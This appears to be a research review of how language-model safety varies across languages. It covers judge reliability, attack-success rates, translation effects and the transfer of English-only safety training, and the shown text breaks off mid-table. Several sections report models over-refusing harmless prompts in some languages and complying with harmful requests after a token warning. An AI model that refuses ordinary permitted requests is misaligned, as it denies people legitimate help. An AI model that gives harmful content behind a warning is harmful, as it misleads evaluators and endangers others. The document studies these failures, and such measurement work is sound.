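The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (January 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tested how answers are judged. Government bodies from nine of the network's members took part, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The exercise covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts dealing with privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent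 crime and jailbreaking, which here means attempts to override a model's instructions.

A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators at the participating institutes then labeled the answers, and their labels were used where the two disagreed. The results come from a single run in each language.

Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, according to the human labels. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, especially outside English. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

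The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. Kiswahili is one of those four, so a language's resources don't reliably predict how well a judge will do in it. Jailbreaking led to the most disagreements outside English, and privacy led to the most in English. Often the judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful content.

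Disagreement in Japanese was thus at least as large as the language gap that the exercise was measuring. The Japanese team's results on 400 prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property show what that does to a score:

| Answers out of 400 | Unacceptable, by people | Unacceptable, by the judge | Refusals, by people | Refusals, by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 | 152 | 67 |
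| Second model | 30 | 11 | 224 | 150 |

The judge flagged about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and about a third of the second's. It never flagged an answer that a person had accepted. A study that used only this judge would have ranked the models correctly but made both look much safer than they were. It would also have reported far fewer refusals.

The judge's errors differ by language, so there is no simple correction for them. In Farsi, the judge detected refusals only at the start of an answer. Models answering in Farsi often explained themselves before declining, which the Farsi annotator linked to a cultural preference for indirect refusals. In Kiswahili, the judge counted significantly more refusals than people did, although it missed at least one answer that began with "Sorry, I can't".

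Human judgments are imperfect too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. One person did all the Farsi annotation. In the Japanese study, annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had labeled it. If that influenced them, the real rate of disagreement with the judge is higher than the reported one.

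A faulty judge can distort the recovered share if safety training changes the fraction of harmful answers the judge misses. If that fraction is the same for each copy of a model, the error cancels, as it does with garbled requests. But English-only training might teach a model to add a warning in Japanese and then comply, and a judge that treats warnings as a sign of safety would score this as an improvement.

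### When the evaluator changes the refusal rate

Azime and colleagues measured refusals with two automatic detectors and got different rates from the same answers. The first, a public multilingual classifier not trained specifically for African languages, processes at most 512 tokens (pieces of words). It detected few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the African languages, with Amharic and Swahili as partial exceptions. The second, which the team trained on AfriGuard's data, could process longer text and gave higher refusal rates in the African languages.

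The researchers suggest that truncation may explain part of the difference. The public classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, so it would miss a refusal that comes late in a long answer. But their own detector also differs in having been trained in the languages concerned, so the comparison can't show how much truncation contributed.

The higher refusal rates may be overestimates. On AfriGuard's test data, the team's detector had an F1 score above 90, while the public classifier stayed below 70. But in that data, every unsafe prompt comes with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. Because the detector reads the prompt as well as the answer, it could score well just by learning to recognize unsafe prompts. If it learned this shortcut, it would count a real model's compliance with an unsafe request as a refusal.

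Truncation can also happen while the model is writing. In Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of answers, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points depending on which part of the prompt was in which language. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the share cut off fell to 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A short limit can by itself create a difference between languages, because an answer may be cut off after the warning but before the harmful part.

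Sometimes the judge gives no verdict. When Azime and colleagues tried Gemini 3.8 Flash as a judge, it failed to give one for 5.2% of the unsafe prompts in English and 36.3% of those in African languages, but for none of the safe prompts. Dropping those cases would base the African-language score on a smaller and probably milder set of prompts. The team instead chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.1% in both. Reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels, but they saw those labels first, which tends to produce more agreement than labeling from scratch.

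### What to ask of a reported gap

The first thing to look for is a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data. Zhou and colleagues compared how often models refused two versions of the same 190 harmful requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four differences were about 5.3 percentage points, and none of them was statistically significant after correction for making six comparisons. For Mistral Small 4, one difference was 13.7 points, with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 18.9, and it remained significant after the correction.

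A five-point gap on a couple of hundred requests may be chance, even if the test includes many paraphrases of each. The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the sample, not the judge's errors. Rescoring with another judge gives some idea of how large those errors are. With a second judge, the difference for Mistral Small 4 was 12.1 points.

A score's reliability also depends on how well the judge agrees with people in the language concerned. An average over several languages can hide poor agreement in one of them, and many studies offer little evidence of agreement at all. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews papers from the main archive of language-technology research. Of the 650 that mentioned judge models, only 33 focused on multilingual or low-resource settings, and only one of those 33 combined the verdicts of several judges.

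High agreement between model judges doesn't show that they agree with people, because the judges may share mistakes. In a check by Choi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 agreed with each other at 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but with human annotators at only 0.59 and 0.69.

Raw agreement percentages can mislead too. Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker per language rate 400 answers, and the judge gave exactly the same rating for 85% in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. A measure that corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more showed no such decline, with scores of 0.72, 0.75 and 0.73. They had no human ratings for Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Instead, they translated the answers into English and had them judged again, which tests whether the judge is consistent but not whether it is right.

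Agreement between judges and people also depends on the label. Zhou and colleagues score refusal and unsafe compliance separately, so an answer that declines and then helps can count as both. In a check of 185 answers, their judges matched people better on refusal than on unsafe compliance. In the French part of the joint exercise, agreement was weaker on refusal. The judge and the annotator agreed on acceptability for 97% of the answers, but in two of the three datasets they disagreed about refusal on 8% of the answers.

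Testing harmless requests as a control can rule out other explanations for a gap between languages. Nawal and colleagues found that four commercial models fetched the web page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. For harmless requests the rate was about 95% in both languages, so the models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. With only the harmful requests, it would have been hard to distinguish this from a general tendency to fetch more pages in Igbo.

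Safety scores can also mislead when a model doesn't answer in the language of the prompt. In the joint exercise, one model answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, although the annotator found its safety in Cantonese reasonably good. In the Japanese test, some models often replied in English, and one did so in 62% of its answers. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it may be of little use to someone who wrote in Japanese, and it doesn't show that the model can refuse in Japanese.

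The language of the answer can also change how often models give harmful answers. When Nawal and colleagues required the same four commercial models to answer in the language of the web page instead of English, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mostly because of Chinese and Hindi. Choi and colleagues instructed every leading global model to answer in the language of the country being tested. A test without that instruction could give a different attack success rate for the same model and requests.

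## How much less safe are models outside English?

The gap varies too much between models for a single figure to describe it. In the largest recent test, one model gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. A second model stayed below 1% in both cases, and a third gave harmful answers more often in English.

### Eight open models in 60 languages

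Neuwinger and colleagues ran about 213,000 prompts from the MSafeTemp test on each of eight open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen), OpenAI (GPT-OSS), Google (Gemma), the Allen Institute for AI (Olmo), Meta (Llama) and a Swiss public research project (Apertus). In the table, the last column gives over-refusal and the others give attack success rates, so lower is better in every column.

| Model | Original English | Rewritten English | Translated | Localized | Harmless prompts refused |
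|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

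The original English requests are the 200 from HarmBench, unchanged. The rewritten ones went through the same paraphrasing and filling in of blanks as the translations, so they make the fairer comparison. Llama's attack success rate is, surprisingly, higher in English than in translation, but the gap shrinks from 7.7 percentage points with the original requests to 2.7 with the rewritten ones.

The English figures are imprecise because they come from only 200 original requests. Llama's 13.0% has a 95% interval from 8.5% to 18.0%, and the intervals for Gemma's original and translated requests overlap. Olmo's gap is far too large to be chance. It had no failures in the 200 original requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, while the interval for its translated requests runs from 12.2% to 15.2%.

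The researchers repeated the test in 44 languages with 500 prompts from another English collection, WildGuardMix, whose requests are longer and often adversarial. Translation shifted the rates for Olmo, Llama and the two older Apertus models each in the same direction as before. Olmo's rate rose from 4.1% on rewritten English to 10.7% in translation, and Llama's fell from 11.9% to 5.6%. But Gemma, which had done slightly better in translation on the HarmBench requests, now did worse, at 3.2% against 1.6% in English. Whether a model does worse in translation can therefore depend on which requests are used.

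All these labels come from one judge model. As a check, two other models relabeled a sample of 5,000 answers from versions of Apertus-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their agreement with the original judge on which answers were harmful was only moderate (0.40 and 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), mainly because the original judge was stricter about partly compliant answers. In the three cases where the original labels showed a gap between English and translated requests, one model's labels showed it every time and the other's showed it twice. The direction of the gap is therefore more certain than its size. The sample included no answers from Olmo, the model with the widest gap.

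### Models that refuse less of everything

Refusals of harmless prompts help explain why the models differ so much. Many models are more willing to refuse in some languages than in others, whether or not the request is harmful:

| Model | Language | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% |
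| Llama-3.3-70B | Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | English | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Albanian | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | English | 0.3% | 33.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Hausa | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | English | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Yoruba | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Llama looks safer in Dutch than in English partly because it refuses more than a quarter of the harmless Dutch prompts. Its average rate of harmful answers in translation is low, but in 15 of the 59 other languages, including Japanese, Korean, Bengali and Yoruba, it gave harmful answers more often than it did on the rewritten English requests.

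Apertus-v1.5 shows the opposite pattern. In English it refuses a third of the harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones by design, so alarming words probably trigger some of its refusals. If the Hausa equivalents of those words don't trigger refusals, then refusals of harmful and harmless prompts would disappear together, as they do here. Human raters disputed many of MSafeTemp's harmless labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but bad labels could hardly explain a fall from 33.0% in English to 0.0% in Hausa.

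Qwen's result is more encouraging because the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba. It does less well on WildGuardMix, where it refuses 17.0% of harmless prompts on average. GPT-OSS has equally low attack success rates, but it refuses 31.8% of harmless prompts in the HarmBench test and 45.1% in WildGuardMix. It refuses consistently across languages, but these results don't show that it accurately recognizes harm in them.

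### What local references add

In a comparison across languages, localized prompts lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench requests for five of seven models, and did not raise it on average. The largest change was for Apertus-70B, whose rate fell by 7.2 points (interval 6.0 to 8.3). The rate for Apertus-8B rose by 2.3 points (interval 1.3 to 3.2).

Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic terms with local ones in 12 languages, keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. Naming a local group or institution made little difference to how often the models failed. Apertus-8B's attack success rate was 11.2% with generic terms and 13.1% with local ones, while Olmo's was 14.0% and 13.3%.

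Using local terms instead of translations changed which requests the models failed on. When at least one kind of prompt drew a harmful answer for a given request and language, both kinds did so less than half the time. About 45% of the failures that only one kind of prompt revealed came from the local terms, so a test that used only translations would have missed them.

The local content may not be the whole reason, because swapping one generic term for another also changes results. For each of the seven models in that analysis, at least 83% of the harmful answers came from sentences that failed with some generic terms and not with others. Two sets of generic terms might therefore produce different results nearly as often as generic and local terms do. Comparing two such sets would show how much of the extra coverage comes from culture and how much from trying more prompts.

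In a few African languages, attack success rates were much higher on prompts with local references. In Hausa, Apertus-v1.5's rate was 11.1% on translated prompts and 38.6% on localized ones. Llama's rose from 11.0% to 19.9% and Gemma's from 5.8% to 10.2%. The localized prompts cover a different mix of requests, which could account for part of the rise, but the mix also differs in other languages, where localized rates were mostly lower.

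### Losing refusals without gaining harmful answers

A model can nearly stop refusing in a language without becoming more harmful in it. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four open models the same 100 harmful prompts in both English and Somali. The prompts came from HarmBench and another English collection, AdvBench, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, verified the translations. Every model received an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and unclear output, which included nonsense and answers in an unrelated language.

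| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Gap in points (95% interval) | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 93 (88 to 98) | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 78 (68 to 87) | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71 (61 to 80) | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 40 (31 to 50) | 10% | 30% |

All four refusal gaps are large and statistically clear, but they are weak evidence about harm. Llama complied with none of the requests in English and 12% in Somali, and Gemma with none in English and 10% in Somali. Qwen complied with 4% in both languages, while Aya complied with 17% in English and 4% in Somali. Dahir read the 30 Somali answers that counted as compliance and found that only nine were coherent passages in Somali, all from Gemma.

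Dahir also tested the models on 50 harmless Somali prompts to see whether they could use the language at all. Gemma stayed on topic for 62% of them, Aya for 22%, Llama for 6% and Qwen for none. Aya refused 34% of these prompts, a far higher rate than for the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali had little to do with whether a prompt was harmful. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the harmless prompts differed in content and Dahir labeled those answers by hand.

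Gemma gives the best evidence of a safety gap because it had some working command of Somali. It refused every request in English, but in Somali it gave a clear response to 70 of the 100 harmful requests and complied with 10 of those 70, or about one in seven. The results for the other three models mainly show that they barely function in Somali.

The labels look reliable. Dahir agreed with the judge on all 74 answers in a spot-check, although Dahir could see the judge's labels and most of the answers were easy to classify. Dahir also labeled by hand another 34 of the 800 answers, which the judge had refused to label. The models are small and were already old when the study appeared, and three of the four ran in a compressed form that may have weakened their Somali further.

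### South Asia and West Africa

*IndicSafe*, published in March 2026, covers larger commercial models and languages with far more speakers. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each of 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. The prompts cover topics such as caste, religion, politics and health, and 125 of the 500 are harmless controls. The researchers collected 60,000 answers from ten models and had GPT-4o judge them. On a sample of 3,000 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on the same scale as before.

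The judge labeled 18.7% of all answers unsafe, but the share varied widely by model, from 1.0% for Grok-3 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 20.7% for GPT-4o mini, 45.5% for Mistral 7B and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5 7B. These shares are not attack success rates, because they include answers to the harmless prompts.

*IndicSafe* uses English as a reference point without reporting separate English rates, so it can show inconsistency between South Asian languages but not the size of the gap with English. Models did better in Hindi and Marathi, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. The paper reports that all 12 translations of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Requiring all 12 to match makes this figure low even when most labels agree. If each translation independently had an 85% chance of receiving the usual label, all 12 would match only 14% of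 the time.

Refusals of harmless prompts were also uneven. Mistral refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, the highest rate for any model and language, whereas across all models and languages only 4% to 9% of the harmless controls led to refusals. Mistral was also among the models with the most unsafe answers, so a single safety score would hide that it was both too strict and too lenient.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found a wide gap between English and four West African languages in Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. But the test had only 14 prompts per language. At that sample size, a 50% refusal rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%, so the ranking of the four West African languages is not reliable.

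The design could also exaggerate the gap. Faruna's software detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The English prompts were blunt, while those in the other languages placed the request in a cultural setting. Faruna considers language the main cause, but the reported rates don't separate the effect of language from that of framing. The results justify a larger test but are weak evidence about the size of the gap.

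### The 24 languages of the European Union

An older study asked directly whether models are less safe in languages with less text. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested five leading models of the time in all 24 official EU languages. They used Google Translate to translate 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts into the other 23 languages, and GPT-4o mini classified the answers. For each model, they then fitted this equation:

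$$
P(\text{harmful request accepted}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x)}}
$$

Here *x* is the logarithm of a language's share of the web archive Common Crawl, β₀ sets the overall level, and β₁ shows how acceptance changes with the amount of text. A negative β₁ means the model accepts more harmful requests in languages with less text.

The link was statistically significant for GPT-4o (β₁ = -0.15) and Mistral Large 2 (β₁ = -0.19) but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B, so even in 2024 the gap depended on the model. If the logarithm is natural, ten times as much text went with about 29% lower odds of acceptance for GPT-4o and 35% lower for Mistral. There was no significant link between text and refusals of harmless prompts for any of the five models.

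Each regression used 2,400 answers, but these came from the same 100 prompts in 24 languages, so they are not independent. Translation errors may also have affected the results. When the team checked 19 harmful prompts that a model had accepted in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation. Common Crawl is only a proxy for the models' training data, since developers choose their own mix of languages.

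In 2023, the first reports, including *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages weakened GPT-4's refusals.

### Which languages have the largest gaps

Models tend to be less safe in low-resource languages, but there are many exceptions. Across MSafeTemp's eight models, the average attack success rate on the HarmBench requests was about 3% in English and German and 2% in French. It was about 9% in Yoruba, Hausa, Bengali and Basque, which were among the highest rates. It was about 8% in Korean, even though Korean has far more text than any of those four.

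Amharic is an exception in the other direction, averaging only about 5%. One possible reason is that models write Amharic too poorly to give a harmful answer. Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most of the Amharic WildGuardMix prompts.

Models may therefore be least safe in languages they can answer coherently in but have not learned to refuse in. This would fit the results for Apertus-70B, whose attack success rate was 24.0% in Hungarian and 21.5% in Croatian but only 7.1% in Zulu. This explanation is a guess, though, because the HarmBench results do not separate refusals from incoherent answers.

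Different models also have different weak languages. In Greek, Olmo's rate was 24.4% and Gemma's was 3.0%. Gemma's highest rate was 10.3%, in Basque. A developer can't assume that another company's list of weak languages applies to its own model.

There is hardly any evidence for the languages with the least text. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025. About 90% of the datasets included a language from the top class of Joshi and colleagues' scale of language resources, and fewer than 8% included one from the bottom class.

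### Which harms have the largest gaps

Olmo is the easiest model to use for this comparison. It gave almost no harmful answers in English, so its rates of harmful answers in translation are nearly the same as the gaps between translation and English. On the translated HarmBench requests, its rates were 19.2% for cybercrime, 17.0% for misinformation, 14.1% for chemical and biological harms and 6.0% for harassment and bullying. Harassment and bullying had the lowest rate for each of the seven models in this breakdown, which did not include Apertus-v1.5.

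With the WildGuardMix prompts, Olmo's rate was 29.7% for digital crimes and 2.6% for sexually explicit and violent content. Both sets of requests suggest that models are particularly weak at handling translated requests about technical wrongdoing, and better at handling abusive or explicit material. However, the number of original requests is small, with HarmBench contributing only 40 on cybercrime and 19 on harassment.

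The evidence on misinformation is less clear. Dahir found that the refusal gap between English and Somali was smallest for misinformation, at 53 points, and largest for privacy, at 80 points. These averages are based on 10 to 20 prompts per category. They also measure lost refusals, most of which became unclear output in Somali, so ranking the categories by harmful answers could give a different order. A category can also have a small gap because models often comply with such requests in English too.

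### Is the gap universal?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude from their review that models are typically safer in English. That is a fair summary of the literature up to mid-2025, but newer results don't support a stronger claim. On the HarmBench requests, Olmo and the three Apertus models had higher attack success rates in translation than in rewritten English. Qwen and GPT-OSS had nearly equal rates in both, and Gemma and Llama were slightly safer in translation. The joint testing exercise also found that both of its models were weaker on privacy in English than in their best other language.

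A weaker version of the claim has better support, since all eight MSafeTemp models did worse in at least one language than in rewritten English. With 59 languages, some would come out worse by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all the differences. Qwen and GPT-OSS, the two models with the lowest rates, both did worst in Zulu, at 1.2% and 3.1%. These rates are low but several times higher than in English.

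Even where the average failure rate is low, as in Yoruba, someone who tries hundreds of variations of a request is much more likely to get a harmful answer than someone who asks once. MSafeTemp had about 870 versions of each HarmBench request, and for 42.5% of the requests, at least one version drew a harmful answer from Qwen. The 42.5% figure can't be compared with Qwen's 0.5% on the original English requests, because each of those was tried only once.

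Qwen's results show that a model can remain almost as safe in dozens of languages as it is in English. It is unclear whether English-only training achieved this, because Alibaba has not released the model's training data, which may include safety examples in other languages.

The evidence on commercial models is dated. The Anthropic model in *IndicSafe* was Claude Sonnet 4, which is much older and less capable than Claude Fable 5.1, the model described in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026). The large gaps in SomaliBench come from small models released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to how today's leading systems behave in Somali.

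## How much safety carries over when only English data is used?

Few developers disclose the languages of their safety data, so tests of released models such as Qwen can't show how much safety carries over from English. Shen and colleagues had this problem with Llama 2 Chat because Meta had not published the source or language mix of its safety data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta states that it did not tune Llama 3 for safety in languages beyond the eight it supports. A refusal in any other language is therefore probably a case of transfer, but not necessarily from English.

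Researchers can avoid the problem by doing the safety training themselves. They take a model without safety training, train it on English examples only, and measure its behavior in other languages before and after. To calculate a recovered share, they also need a second copy of the model trained on data that includes those other languages, which many experiments lack.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

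The most encouraging result comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), who found in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that English-only training also reduced toxicity in other languages. They used DPO to train several open-weight models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one, and tested the models in 17 languages on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Most of these models had no earlier preference training, and the training data dealt only with toxicity, so other kinds of data are unlikely to explain the reduction.

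The models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated them. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged across the languages:

| Model | Before training | After English-only training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
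| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

Two sizes of BLOOM, another multilingual model, also improved. The measure is strict, since one toxic continuation in 25 counts against the model. Llama 3's 20.1% is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, not the share of its text that was toxic. Llama 3's average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.184 to 0.063.

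Li and colleagues did not train comparison copies in the other languages, so the exact recovered share is unknown, but a minimum can be calculated from the average rates. The rate cannot fall below zero, so data in the other languages could have lowered mGPT's rate by at most 46.8 percentage points. English data alone lowered it by 42.9 points, so mGPT's recovered share is at least 0.92. By the same reasoning, the share is at least 0.69 for Llama 3 and 0.59 for Aya.

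Results for individual languages differed from the averages. For mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Of the languages tested, those four had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Perspective API doesn't support low-resource languages, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect in Hausa or Somali. Li and colleagues also did not separately measure how much the training reduced culture-specific toxicity.

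The training made the models' text somewhat worse. Perplexity, measured here by how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 18.7 to 23.7 for mGPT and from 16.3 to 19.9 for Llama 3. The larger models' continuations also became less varied. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but raised perplexity further, so the reduction in toxicity depends partly on how much fluency the researchers were willing to lose. The training seems to have left general ability intact, at least in the larger BLOOM model, the only one they checked. Its scores on three standard tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese changed by less than 0.7 points.

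The models learned to continue text in a less toxic direction, which is a different skill from declining a request. In one example, a Spanish prompt opens with a speaker making a violent, hateful threat. Before training, mGPT continued with more abuse. Afterward, it turned the passage into a news report in which the president confirms some deaths, but it did not refuse or object.

### Refusals in ten languages

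Shen and colleagues studied harmful requests. They started from the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which had no safety training, and used HH-RLHF, a collection of English preference data from Anthropic. They used ten languages, classing English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French as high-resource, and Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh (a variety of Mongolian) as low-resource. They used software to translate the English data into the other nine languages.

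Fine-tuning the model on English alone, or on another high-resource language alone, lowered the rate of harmful responses only in high-resource languages. Fine-tuning it on a low-resource language alone did not lower the rate in either high-resource or low-resource languages.

Next they trained two versions of the model on a mixture of all ten languages. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the translated preferences. The table compares both with the base model and Llama 2 Chat. As in their GPT-4 test, the harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers.

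| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 2 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the mixture | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and 9.8 points in low-resource ones. The paper reports the high-resource improvement as 23.0 points, which doesn't match its own rates. All three of its high-resource improvements are 3 points too large, apparently because the researchers subtracted from the low-resource baseline of 80.4%. The gap between the two groups is therefore smaller than the reported figures suggest.

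The low-resource results are also fragile because the base model gave a relevant answer to only about a quarter of the requests. The average rates imply an attack success rate of roughly 20% in low-resource languages before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model refused a slightly larger share of the requests it understood, but it also understood slightly more requests.

These results, often cited as evidence that refusal doesn't transfer, show a broader failure. English labels did not help in Hausa, and neither did training on a low-resource language alone. Even the mixture, which included all five low-resource languages, improved results by less than 10 points on average. Because that improvement is so small, the share of it that English-only training recovers would be a poor measure of transfer.

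### The pretraining argument

Shen and colleagues conclude that the model probably saw too little text in low-resource languages during pretraining to learn much from safety labels in those languages. Before safety training, the rate of harmful responses was about the same in high- and low-resource languages, so the gap between them opened during that training. But the training data had the same examples in every language, so a shortage of safety labels in Hausa or Igbo could not have caused the gap. Training on a low-resource language alone didn't help either.

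The reward model's accuracy gives some support to this argument. The model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance, even though its training data included translated labels in those languages. A random reward would also explain why reinforcement learning undid most of the benefit of fine-tuning in low-resource languages, where the harmful rate rose from 70.6% back to 78.0%. It would not explain the similar rise in high-resource languages.

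Shen and colleagues also tested the idea more directly with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2. They present this as evidence that more pretraining text helps. However, ALMA's rate in high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower, at 55.0% compared with 57.4%. If scarce text were the main limit, the extra pretraining should have helped more in the languages that lacked text. An equal improvement could simply mean that ALMA is a slightly better model.

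Translation quality is another possible explanation. The mixture had equal numbers of examples in each language, but their quality may have differed. A fairly small translation model produced all the non-English training data. If its Kamba was garbled, training on Kamba would have failed even if the model being trained knew the language well. The same system translated the test requests, so errors there could have hidden some of the improvement.

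Both explanations may be right, because translation systems and chatbots both do worse in languages with little text. But fixing a pretraining bottleneck requires more text in the language, while fixing bad labels requires better translators or native speakers.

Shen and colleagues normally trained only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. When they trained the whole model instead, the harmful rate in low-resource languages was 70.0%, almost the same as with the adapter, so the adapter did not cause the high rate.

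### Why the two experiments disagree

The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different languages. Li and colleagues did not test Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh or Urdu, the languages in which Shen and colleagues saw the weakest results. Both teams found that English data helped in high-resource languages, although Li and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues' results as showing limited transfer to Chinese. Li and colleagues also found that mGPT improved least in the languages with the least pretraining text. Both experiments therefore fit a pattern in which transfer is weaker for languages with less text.

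The task probably matters too. Both teams trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so their results can be roughly compared. English-only training reduced its chance of a toxic continuation by 61%. Fine-tuning on the mixture reduced its rate of harmful responses in high-resource languages by only 26%, even though the mixture included data in those languages.

A model can produce less toxic continuations of a text by making certain words and themes less likely. Li and colleagues trace the transfer of this behavior across languages to neurons that respond to toxic content in many languages. Refusal is harder because a harmful request can consist entirely of ordinary words. The model has to infer what the person wants and then give a different kind of answer.

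The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams also used different data, measures and training methods. Li and colleagues used DPO, while Shen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to reduce toxicity with supervised fine-tuning transferred poorly across languages, so DPO might partly explain their success.

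### The same method on a different task

An experiment on Aya makes it less likely that DPO is the whole explanation. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23 8B, one of the models that Li and colleagues had made less toxic, to give better answers in general. They did not test safety. Aya supports 23 languages and had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training.

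They compared English-only preference data with a mixture of all 23 languages, each with about 50,000 prompts. They also compared DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then judged each trained model's answers against the original Aya's and could declare a tie.

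The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won minus the share it lost. The figures for the 22 other languages after training on all 23 are calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Training data | Margin in English | Margin in the 22 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English only | 18.5 | 2.0 |
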